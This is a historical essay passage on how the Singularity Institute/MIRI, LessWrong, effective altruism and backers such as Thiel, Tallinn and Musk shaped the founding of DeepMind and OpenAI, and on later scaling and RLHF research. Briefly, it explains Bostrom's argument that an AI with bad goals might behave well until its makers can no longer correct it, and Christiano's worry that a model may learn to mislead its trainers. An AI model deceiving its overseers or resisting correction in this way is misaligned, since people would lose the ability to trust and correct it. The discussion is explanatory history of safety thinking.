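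The Summits had more influence through the people who met there. Several speakers later wrote about superintelligent AI, including David Chalmers, who named the proportionality thesis. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists a 2010 talk by Demis Hassabis about neuroscience and machine learning. Hassabis used the occasion to meet Thiel, who soon invested in his new company, DeepMind.

### Fellows and workshops

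From 2009 the institute invited promising people to live and work with its staff for weeks or months as visiting fellows. Many fellows had first heard of the institute through LessWrong. In *Call for New SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a Rolling Basis*, a Swedish software developer described giving up his holiday for the 2009 summer programme. He spent five weeks with what he called the smartest and most dedicated people he had ever met, and helped with the Summit's website and *The Uncertain Future*, an online tool that let people put probabilities on future technologies.

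Fellows received room and board, and some also received $1,500 a month. By early 2011 the programme cost about $15,000 a month, more than a third of the institute's spending. The staff told Karnofsky that it had "almost paid for itself" in donations. If so, fellows who had come to help with research, or their friends, donated nearly as much as the programme cost. The staff listed "evangelism" among their main activities, by which they meant getting more people interested and preparing for a team that could build a Friendly AI.

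In the summer of 2011 the institute ran a "minicamp" and a longer "boot camp" to teach rationality in person. The staff wanted another organisation to take over this work so they could concentrate on AI. The new organisation's founders filed the paperwork that July, and in May 2012 the institute announced its name, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). CFAR was fully independent by 2013, and Open Philanthropy gave it just over $1 million in 2016.

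When CFAR separated from the institute, some donors who had funded the institute for its rationality work moved their money to CFAR, as both organisations had planned. For those donors, at least, an interest in rationality had not led to support for the institute's work on AI.

### Houses, salaries and standing

Members of LessWrong picked up a vocabulary as they read. They "updated" on evidence, measured benefits in "utilons", and blamed misunderstandings on "inferential distance", the number of unfamiliar steps between two people's assumptions. These words save time among people who know them. They also show who has done the reading, and make it easy to classify an outsider's objection as a familiar error.

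Some members also lived and worked within the community. In 2011 the institute worked out of four apartments in downtown Berkeley, and other rationalists shared houses around the Bay Area. A person who moved there could have housemates, friends and a job that all came through the same blog. They could therefore have a lot to lose by changing their mind, even if nobody pressured them.

Donors' money paid for much of the writing. The institute paid Yudkowsky about $80,000 a year in 2011, when his main task was turning the Sequences into two books on rationality, and its strategic plan that year included keeping LessWrong active by publishing posts. This work took time away from research. A commenter under *How Are You Going to Address the Perceived and Actual Lack of Rigor Associated with SIAI?* noted that Yudkowsky had done a disproportionate share of the institute's technical work, and that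 he had been busy for years with blogging and the book, partly to recruit a bigger team.

Donating earned people standing. The institute kept a public list of donors, and its matching challenges gave people an occasion to announce their donations. In a comment under *MIRI's Winter 2013 Matching Challenge* (2013), one longtime supporter wrote that a cheque for $10,000 was in the mail, adding that he probably did not qualify for the match and was happier with the organisation than ever. This moved the synagogue's method online and, as Yudkowsky had wanted, let readers see that other people gave.

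### The neighbours who counted lives

While LessWrong was growing, another group had begun making similar calculations from a different starting point. Effective altruism, which got its name in 2011, is a movement that uses evidence and expected value to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. Its first organisations included GiveWell and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income, and they dealt mainly with global poverty. Their work did not depend on beliefs about superintelligence. But anyone who compares charities by lives saved per dollar already accepts the lesson of the oil-soaked birds, that the number helped matters, and would need to accept only one or two more estimates to agree with the institute's case.

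In its 2011 plan, the institute called for closer ties with what it termed the optimal philanthropy community, whose members it thought likely to sympathise with its goals. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, had an author page for Yudkowsky that used the institute's old name. The editors of his collected essays, *Rationality: A–Z*, later described them as an introduction to the ideas behind LessWrong, MIRI, CFAR and "substantial parts of the effective altruist community".

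### Persuasion or selection

Members generally say that good arguments persuaded them. The fullest account from these years is an anonymous one in MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014). The donor relied heavily on LessWrong in deciding to give, and checked the institute's own papers later, mostly as a precaution. Karnofsky's critique of the institute was one of the donor's biggest reasons for trusting it. The donor thought several of his objections, including the one about tool AI, were plainly wrong, and the institute's replies matched the reasons the donor had already thought of. The same thing happened in many smaller discussions. The donor concluded that intelligent people often misunderstand the problem, and that very few organisations could be relied on to work on it.

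The donor recognized that someone who had learned about the subject from Yudkowsky was likely to be biased towards his view, and that dismissing so many clever people so quickly was a warning sign. After four months of reading and reflection, the donor respected the critics more but still held the same conclusion. A matching challenge that summer finally prompted the gift.

The donor thought for four months, longer than most people spend deciding on a donation, but part of the reasoning is weak. People argue badly about unfamiliar claims whether or not the claims are true, so poor objections are little evidence that a claim is true. They are better evidence for the donor's narrower point about who else could be trusted with the work. MIRI also collected such stories to find out what it was doing right, so the series would not have included a reader who thought for four months and decided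 not to donate.

A community can come to agree without anyone being persuaded, if people who already agree are more likely to stay. Suppose 1,000 people find LessWrong, and half are inclined from the start to believe the argument about AI. If 60 percent of those people stay, but only 20 percent of the others do, then 300 of the 400 regulars, or three quarters, will be believers. A newcomer who treats this majority as the verdict of 400 careful thinkers gives it far too much weight.

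The institute's friends sometimes judged success in a way that made this hard to notice. A commenter on *The Singularity Wars* confirmed that the focus on rationality had been "quite purposeful". Writing about technology had not attracted enough people who could think about the future in "non-crazy ways", so Yudkowsky had built a community around good thinking. Once it had enough people who could see that human values are complex and easily lost, the institute began to push AI again. By that standard, thinking well includes accepting one of the institute's main premises.

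Members rewarded some disagreement. Karnofsky's long attack on the institute became the most popular post in the site's history, though Yudkowsky's ban on Roko's post had shown there were limits. MIRI found it very difficult to win donors who had not spent a long time around effective altruism, rationality or existential risk, so it decided to send new contacts to those communities before asking them for money. This difficulty would be equally expected if the argument is sound but takes months to absorb, or if the communities filter out everybody who is not already inclined to agree. A survey of donors cannot settle which explanation is right, because it reaches only the people who stayed.

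### Giving up the word

By 2012 the word "singularity" had become a nuisance because people confused the Singularity Institute with Singularity University, which was also in the Bay Area. The university, which Kurzweil had helped to found in 2008, taught entrepreneurs about promising new technology, while the institute thought one such technology, AI, might kill everyone. *The Singularity Wars* describes years of mix-ups, and university graduates who said they had been "at Singularity" last week, as one might say "at Harvard". Kurzweil had also sat on the institute's board, though a commenter who had gone through the minutes believed that, because of a misunderstanding, Kurzweil hadn't known he was a member for most of that time.

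In February 2009 Yudkowsky said that the institute might have to change its name, but nobody had thought of a good one. In December 2012 Singularity University bought the Summit and the "Singularity" brand. On 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The new name also avoided "artificial intelligence", which, according to the insider's history, had been a taboo phrase in the software industry since the field collapsed in the early 1990s.

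Supporters seem to have been relieved. One wrote that it had been bizarre for the institute to give stage time to people who did not really agree with it, and expected to donate more now that this had stopped. Yudkowsky later told Horgan that "singularity" had taken on incompatible meanings and that he no longer used the word.

On 11 April 2013, about 50 people came to a party in San Francisco to celebrate the institute's relaunch as a centre for mathematical research. Yudkowsky was in the middle of a workshop with 11 visiting researchers. Muehlhauser (2013) reported in *MIRI's April newsletter* that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, had commented on a draft of the institute's first mathematical result within hours of its release.

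## 2010 to 2017: the founding money of DeepMind and OpenAI

Thiel and Tallinn, the institute's best-known backers, also bought shares in DeepMind. Three men had started the company in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do practically any intellectual task a person can. The institute had promised not to build such a machine until someone proved it safe. In 2015, alarm at DeepMind's progress under its new owner, Google, led Elon Musk, Sam Altman and several researchers to found OpenAI.

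### Shane Legg's quarrel with the institute

DeepMind was linked to the singularitarians through Shane Legg, who founded it with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg had written his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, under Marcus Hutter, and won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch. In 2011 he gave even odds that human-level machine intelligence would exist by 2028. He told TIME that he had first made this forecast more than two decades before the interview, and he has traced it to Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, so the belief came from singularitarian writing, though not from Yudkowsky's. He often brought up AGI and its dangers to see how people reacted, because many found the subject "completely bonkers".

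Legg shared the institute's fears but disagreed with its plan. In a 2009 blog post, quoted in the LessWrong post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, he wrote that the institute seemed to trust only a single, centrally planned project that worked towards a provably correct design. He thought backing only one project, and such a constrained one, made failure almost certain. He preferred a kind of venture-capital firm for AGI, which would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. When one team started to succeed, everyone would concentrate on making its design as safe as possible.

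The disagreement was about whether anyone can make a machine safe before knowing how it works. Legg later called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would operate, so he expected any abstract theory of its safety to be very shaky. But his own plan requires the leading team to turn to safety when success is close, which is also when it has most to lose by slowing down. The plan works best if one owner controls all the serious teams. The institute had not always backed a single approach either. In 2008 it helped pay to start OpenCog, an open-source AGI project led by the researcher Ben Goertzel.

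On Halloween 2009 Legg spoke to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reported that the last of Legg's 43 slides set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. In 2011, when Legg had been trying to build AGI at DeepMind for about a year, an interviewer asked him how likely AI was to cause human extinction soon after reaching human level. "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," he answered, adding that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered disease. He also feared that once large companies and governments took the danger seriously, they might panic and start an arms race.

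### Three investors

Legg and Hassabis needed an investor who would take them seriously. A *Book Review* on the blog Millicosm retells the account of their search in Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind that drew on unusual access to Hassabis. Legg took Hassabis to the 2010 Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Cade Metz's history of deep learning, *Genius Makers* (2021), puts Thiel's share of the first round at £1.4 million out of about £2 million.

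Thiel seems to have wanted an unfashionable investment that might bring an enormous return. Shortform (2026), summarizing a podcast interview with Mallaby, names Luke Nosek as the partner at Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, who championed the investment when most people considered AI a dead end. By late 2012 Thiel had decided against investing more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to a *Book review* of Mallaby on LessWrong. Someone who thought the company might determine humanity's future probably wouldn't lose interest because others had begun to agree. Thiel's decision fits Karnofsky's guess in 2012 that Thiel backed the institute because he liked ambitious technology.

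Tallinn invested in DeepMind because he was afraid. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) describes how he was a sceptic until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009. He said he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He joined DeepMind's board, and his fund bought shares in its second and third funding rounds and ended up owning about 1 percent of the company. When a writer later described DeepMind as funded by Tallinn and Thiel, Tallinn objected that this was misleading because he had not taken part in the first round.

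Tallinn's strategy works only if the company would have raised the money anyway. In that case, each dollar he invests replaces one from someone less careful, and the research goes no faster. But if the company is short of willing investors, his money pays for research that would not otherwise have happened. DeepMind was increasingly short of money before its sale, so some of his investment probably paid for additional research. The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution* adds that he also invests to have a voice in companies he thinks may take too much risk, though an owner of 1 percent cannot outvote anybody. By 2023 Tallinn had concluded that the plan had failed.

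Musk, who ran SpaceX and Tesla, invested $5 million after meeting Hassabis in 2012, according to Walter Isaacson's biography of him. In a 2014 television interview, Musk said he wanted to keep an eye on AI and was not looking for a return. Of the three, only Thiel appears to have invested for profit, but his money came first, when DeepMind had the fewest alternatives.

### Sold to Google

Musk boasted about his investment to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, which may have helped interest Google in DeepMind. Musk then tried to buy the company himself in early 2014, saying he wanted to safeguard it for humanity. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to realize that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing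 power. Google reportedly paid $650 million, nearly 300 times Thiel's first investment.

The sale ended whatever influence Tallinn and Musk had as shareholders. DeepMind's founders, Suleyman above all, pressed Google for an ethics and safety board to replace that influence. In 2015 Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, attended a meeting of this board, held at SpaceX, and heard DeepMind's plans. Both then backed OpenAI, and Hassabis believed they had used what they heard to double-cross him.

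Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", but he shared its hope for a "singleton", a project so far ahead that it would have no rivals to race. He imagined elite scientists in a secluded research centre, working only on a safe superintelligence. The institute had wanted a similar project, staffed by its own people. Musk came to see a singleton under Google as the outcome to prevent, partly because Page had told him it was "speciesist" to worry about machines replacing humanity.

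### A book and a conference

In the summer of 2014 Oxford University Press published Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a scholarly book that presented many of the arguments from SL4 and Overcoming Bias. Like Yudkowsky after his change of mind, Bostrom thought that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He also argued that protecting itself and acquiring resources would help a machine achieve very different goals. An AI with bad goals might behave well while it was weak, to avoid being corrected by its makers, and then behave badly once they could no longer correct it. If so, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of good goals.

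Bostrom thought a fast takeoff likely enough that the first project to succeed might gain a lead nobody could overcome. Hanson and Yudkowsky had left the question of a fast takeoff open in 2008, and Bostrom had little new data on it. He inferred that a race would be dangerous, because a team that fears losing has a reason to skimp on safety, and he favoured collaboration.

His readers in Silicon Valley accepted his warning more readily than his advice. In August 2014 Musk recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman, who then ran Y Combinator (YC), a firm that funds and advises new companies, praised the book on his blog in February 2015. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The people he thanked for reading drafts included Dario Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser,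 who still ran MIRI.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had helped to found, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Vinge, Hanson, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Tallinn attended, as did Hassabis, Legg, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google. Many attendees signed an open letter that called for research to keep AI reliable and beneficial. Within days Musk pledged $10 million for such research, considerably more than MIRI had taken in from 2009 to 2013. The conference helped to make the subject respectable among AI researchers. Before the end of the year, Musk and Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI to build AGI.

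### Altman's email

Musk later sued OpenAI, and the case made many of the founders' emails public. OpenAI published others to defend itself. Both sides chose documents to suit their own purposes, but the messages were written at the time, so they are better evidence than anyone's later recollections.

On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He said that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would earn startup-style rewards. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation".

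Altman's reasoning resembles Vinge's argument of 1993 that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. But one more builder can do harm even if nobody can stop AI, because competition may leave every team less time for safety. Let q be the chance that the newcomer wins, and let a and b be the chances of a good outcome if the newcomer or Google wins. If the extra competition lowers both chances by r, starting the new project helps only when

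q(a − b) > r

If the newcomer has a one in four chance of winning and would be ten percentage points safer than Google, its entry does more harm than good when the race lowers everyone's safety by more than 2.5 points. Altman did not mention this loss of safety in his message. He also assumed that he and Musk would be safer than Google, which any ambitious founder can assume about themselves.

In June Altman sent a fuller plan. The lab would create the first general AI, use it for "individual empowerment", and treat safety as a first-class requirement. A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that was not obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also funded Open Philanthropy. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

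That November Greg Brockman, who became OpenAI's chief technology officer, sent Musk a draft announcement. Musk wanted a much bigger number than $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He proposed a $1 billion commitment and wrote, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." On 11 December OpenAI announced itself as a nonprofit with $1 billion in commitments. Its named backers included Musk, Altman, Brockman, Hoffman, Thiel and Amazon's cloud-computing business.

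Musk gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and OpenAI has said that other donors gave more than $90 million. Together, these donations come to only about 13 percent of the headline figure. OpenAI had said in the announcement that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in its first few years, but researchers could see at once from the large figure that the new lab could afford to hire them.

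OpenAI was competing with DeepMind before it launched. On the day OpenAI was announced, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and asked to raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. The founding researchers had accepted $175,000 a year, and soon earned $275,000. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman to offer even more. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

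### Should AI be open?

OpenAI's founders said they would spread AI as widely as possible, so that no company or person could control it. Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex, objected in an essay called *Should AI Be Open?* He argued that if superintelligence arrives suddenly, and a safe version is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing the research gives it to people who will not bother with safety. A careful team that kept its work secret could use its lead to make the machine safe, but would lose that lead by publishing. On this argument, openness protects people against a few owners controlling a powerful AI, but makes things worse if the main danger is an AI that nobody controls.

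The number of groups matters a great deal here. Suppose each group that could build a superintelligence has a 2 percent chance of carelessly releasing a dangerous one. With one group the risk is 2 percent. With fifty groups working independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64 percent

In a hard takeoff, one such release may be enough to cause a catastrophe. In a soft takeoff, the other forty-nine groups have AIs of similar strength and can contain the damage, and OpenAI was relying on this. The dispute was therefore mostly about the speed of takeoff, which neither side could measure.

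On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court documents sent Musk the essay and warned that open development might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever, who had left Google to become OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour. He agreed that openness would be a mistake if a hard takeoff was coming and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, so it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, at least for recruitment.

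Musk replied, "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024 after he sued. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) covered the release, which also showed Musk arguing that only Tesla could hope to rival Google.

Sutskever conceded Alexander's main point but did not say how OpenAI would know when to stop publishing. A hard takeoff might come without warning, and other groups would already have everything OpenAI had released. The founders did not completely hide that they might stop sharing research. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a reply to a fact-checker at Wired which said that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be later. But outsiders got a simpler idea of what OpenAI had promised from its name and launch announcement.

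### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

Open Philanthropy had shared some of Alexander's doubts. Its *OpenAI general support* (2017), which lists his essay among its sources, says Open Philanthropy disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly. It thought broad distribution might help, but that keeping some breakthroughs secure might also prove important. By March 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to that view, and Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million over three years. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its work on safety and governance.

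MIRI, which had worked on the safety of superintelligence for far longer than OpenAI, received $500,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017. The OpenAI grant was about seven times as large as the two together. In 2012 Karnofsky had doubted that a small institute could usefully theorise about machines nobody yet knew how to build. The OpenAI grant reflected similar reasoning. If transformative AI arrived within twenty years, Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It hoped that a close partnership would teach its own staff about the field, make safety research more respectable and create careers in it. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to press for research on alignment and future policy problems.

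To be as cost-effective as the health charity that saves a life for $5,000, the grant had to raise humanity's chance of survival by 7.5 in 10 million. That is a small change for an organisation likely to be central to the development of AI. But the grant was for general support, and most of OpenAI's work at the time went into making AI more capable, so the grant could also have lowered humanity's chance of survival.

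The argument therefore rested on what Karnofsky could do on the board. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, questioned the price of the seat. One suggested explanation was that Open Philanthropy badly wanted to spend $30 million on AI and no other group could absorb that much. Hoffman replied that this contradicted Open Philanthropy's own statement that the main benefit was the partnership.

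It is also unclear whether the money obtained the board seat. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant recalled that Altman was relaxed about the grant and was inviting Karnofsky to take part, not selling him a seat. If Karnofsky could have joined for a smaller gift, much of the $30 million bought AI research that Open Philanthropy had no special reason to want. Another commenter pointed out that it is hard to establish what any single director changed.

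The grant page also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano both worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. According to the page, Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI and DeepMind to be the two organisations best placed to matter. The advisers may well have been right, but a grantmaker that relies on its friends' judgement of their own employer has weak protection against their enthusiasm, even if it is sincere.

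Few foundations would have published such details, and Open Philanthropy generally stopped doing so from August 2017. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, some disclosures seemed to intrude needlessly on the privacy of staff and grantees. It removed most of the old ones but kept a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or needed in order to understand a grant.

### What donations could not buy

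Four months after the grant, Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI had to grow from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He had explained in June that a large cluster of computers used to let a lab run more experiments but not bigger ones, so universities could compete with Google. Hundreds of chips could now work on one experiment, he said, and a lab without them would fall behind. He thought the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion. He wrote that with enough money, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Vinge had used nearly the same words in 1993 to describe what people could still influence.

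Ten billion dollars was more than seventy times what donors ever gave OpenAI. People who believed in superintelligence had given enough to start OpenAI, but to keep competing it needed investors who expected a return. In a timeline published during the lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) says its leaders and Musk agreed in the summer of 2017 to create a for-profit company. They fell out over who would control it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, to be chief executive and, by OpenAI's account, to have absolute control. Brockman and Sutskever insisted on an ironclad guarantee that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, then left the board in February 2018.

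The founders' beliefs made this dispute more bitter than an ordinary quarrel over shares. If, as they believed, the first AGI might decide the future, control of the company that built it mattered more than profit. Musk had helped start OpenAI to keep Hassabis and Google from controlling AGI, and his colleagues refused to give him control of OpenAI for much the same reason.

In the lawsuit, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". He asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, including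 one against Microsoft, an OpenAI investor. The jurors therefore did not decide whether the founders had broken a promise to their donors. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that the deadlines for the three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, and that Musk vowed to appeal.

### Would the companies have existed anyway?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested him and many others in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Yudkowsky had wanted the opposite for two decades, and Altman was partly teasing a critic. But Altman is a first-hand witness to OpenAI's founding, and his blog posts and emails from 2015 also show him working from the premises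 of Bostrom's book with help from the institute's friends.

The case that singularitarian beliefs influenced DeepMind's funding depends on how scarce money for AGI was in 2010. Thiel supplied most of the first round, and Yudkowsky had introduced him to the founders at an event that Thiel's donations helped pay for. Without that introduction, Hassabis and Legg would have had to find somebody else willing to fund AGI research before it had produced anything.

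Hassabis and Legg would certainly have kept looking for funding. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and computer game designer, and Mallaby portrays him as hoping to surpass Newton and Einstein. Legg had held his forecast for about a decade. Their prospects also improved quickly, for reasons unrelated to the institute. In the autumn of 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and their teacher Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in ImageNet, a yearly contest in recognising photographs. The network's top five guesses missed the right label for about 15 percent of the pictures, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. Google bought the three men's small company a few months later. By early 2014, Google and Facebook were bidding for DeepMind itself.

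If DeepMind had failed to raise money in 2010, its founders could probably have raised it by 2013, or taken jobs at Google and done similar work there. The network most likely let the company start two or three years earlier and stay independent long enough to bargain over safety. That head start was valuable to DeepMind, but it did not determine whether a large company would pursue general AI.

The beliefs mattered more to OpenAI. In 2015 a researcher who only wanted to work on neural networks could do so at Google or Facebook for more money, and investors had no obvious reason to fund a nonprofit. OpenAI needed a rich backer who believed, as Musk did, that AGI was coming, that it might be catastrophic, and that Google was the wrong owner. Without Musk and Altman, Sutskever might well have stayed at Google, where researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals,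 in 2017. The technology would probably have arrived anyway, but with fewer companies racing to build it.

OpenAI's founding also depended on DeepMind. When Altman wrote that someone other than Google should get there first, Google's best chance of being first was DeepMind, which Thiel had financed after Yudkowsky introduced him to its founders. Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. His reviewer on LessWrong is not convinced, and notes that Musk and Altman seem to have started it for reasons unrelated to China, the rival that people now most often cite to justify it.

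## 2018 to 2022: safety researchers who built larger models

OpenAI got its first money from people who feared superintelligence, and several of the researchers it hired shared that fear. From 2018, these researchers and like-minded ones at DeepMind and later Anthropic did much of the work that turned language models into chatbots. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. Most of the researchers called their work alignment research, which is meant to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Capabilities research, by contrast, is meant to make the systems more able.

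Safety researchers gave four main reasons for building the systems they feared. They argued that safety research needs the most capable models, that careful people should lead development, that progress now would prevent a more sudden jump later, and that someone else would build the systems anyway. Each reason can be right, but only under conditions that were hard to check at the time.

### Superintelligence without a new theory

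Yudkowsky and his institute thought people would have to understand minds far better before they could build a safe superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who had written on LessWrong since 2010 and worked on some of the same mathematics, came to think that people might build AGI with existing methods. He called this "prosaic AGI" and, like Hanson, expected a gradual takeoff.

In *What just happened?* (2026), a history of the period that is partly a confession, Richard Ngo says Christiano has been right on both points so far. Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021.

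If AGI is going to be prosaic, safety researchers can start work on the neural networks they have. Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team, went further in a long document from about 2018, which he never released. He argued for what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, that ability comes mainly from applying more computing power. Very few researchers believed this at the time. Those who did could either prepare for the machines other people would build or build them first.

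### Larger models for the sake of safety

Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever did most of the work on OpenAI's first GPT, from 2018. It had 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns. Amodei then pushed for GPT-2 (2019), which had 1.5 billion, and GPT-3 (2020), which had 175 billion and needed 10,000 graphics processors to train.

According to Ngo, Amodei defended this growth largely as a way to help alignment research. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". His colleague Geoffrey Irving told Mallaby that the team had struggled to make language models obey instructions, and then decided to make them stronger. Christiano has told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2.

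The argument was partly sound. Nobody could have discussed human values with the first GPT, and researchers cannot study a failure that no existing model can produce. Safety researchers therefore need access to capable models, but this justifies building a more capable model than anyone else has only if the problem they want to study is missing from every existing model. Even then, the research has to yield something useful before the new model's successors arrive. If safety teams build each new model in order to study it, models keep getting more capable and the same reason always applies to building the next one.

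Amodei's team also measured what the extra computing power bought. In a paper of January 2020 on "scaling laws", OpenAI's researchers reported that a language model's prediction error L falls smoothly as the computing power C used to train it rises:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the error by about 11 percent. This pattern held over many orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate how well a larger model would perform before paying for it. Ngo says the paper did a lot to persuade academic researchers that AGI was plausible.

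He first cited its publication as proof that Amodei would not hold back even the research that most accelerated AI development. He withdrew the charge after readers replied. One pointed out that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei had opposed publishing it.

### Learning from human feedback

The method that made these models easy to use came from Christiano's programme. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers from a model. A second network learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will like, so nobody has to write down what makes an answer good. Training then adjusts the model to produce answers that the second network scores highly.

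Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, Amodei and Legg, published the first major demonstration of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices. Christiano (2023) recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he considered using artificial feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

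Christiano never thought RLHF would be enough for a superintelligence. People can approve of a wrong answer that looks right, and a system that understands its trainers may learn to mislead them. He was more interested in schemes where AI systems help people judge work too difficult to judge alone. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. But all such schemes need a model that can learn from expensive human judgements, and most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought that impractical. He wanted to show that it worked so that people would take an interest in its remaining problems.

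Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017. The next year he started a larger team, which first applied the method to language models in 2019. After he left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Some of the team then began putting it into products. Ryan Lowe eventually led this work, which produced InstructGPT. OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, a year after Christiano had left to return to theory.

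Ngo thinks a far-sighted person who wanted only capability would have done very little in this sequence differently. He writes that the more principled methods that were supposed to follow RLHF mostly never came. Sam Marks, who leads the team at Anthropic that studies how people can supervise very capable AI, defended the order of work. He replied that if researchers had skipped RLHF and gone straight to debate, they could not have told whether any success came from the debate or simply from the human judgements. Working in this order is ordinary good practice in science, but it also means that a safety programme will produce its most commercially useful results first. Its backers have to trust that the researchers will reach the later steps before the product gets ahead of their work.

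### DeepMind changes direction

In 2018 few people at DeepMind worked on language. Legg had recently founded two teams that took AGI unusually seriously. One worked on AGI safety. Some of Ngo's friends there nicknamed the other the "danger team" because it was trying to build AGI. It trained AIs to control bodies in simulated worlds, and for a while it was developing a huge virtual world called Gaia, where agents would hunt and eat one another, repeating parts of evolution. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it.

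Hassabis doubted that a system could learn much from text without some contact with the physical world. Irving, who had seen OpenAI's work from inside, disagreed. He had first argued at OpenAI that people are in contact with the world and have already put what they know into words, and at DeepMind he rewrote the argument under the title "Language Is Enough". In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, which had 280 billion parameters. Irving then led Sparrow (2022), a chatbot trained with RLHF. The Sparrow paper presented the chatbot as a way of improving alignment, and Ngo considers Sparrow important to the later development of Gemini, Google's main AI model. Hassabis had thought RLHF too easy to work, but said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

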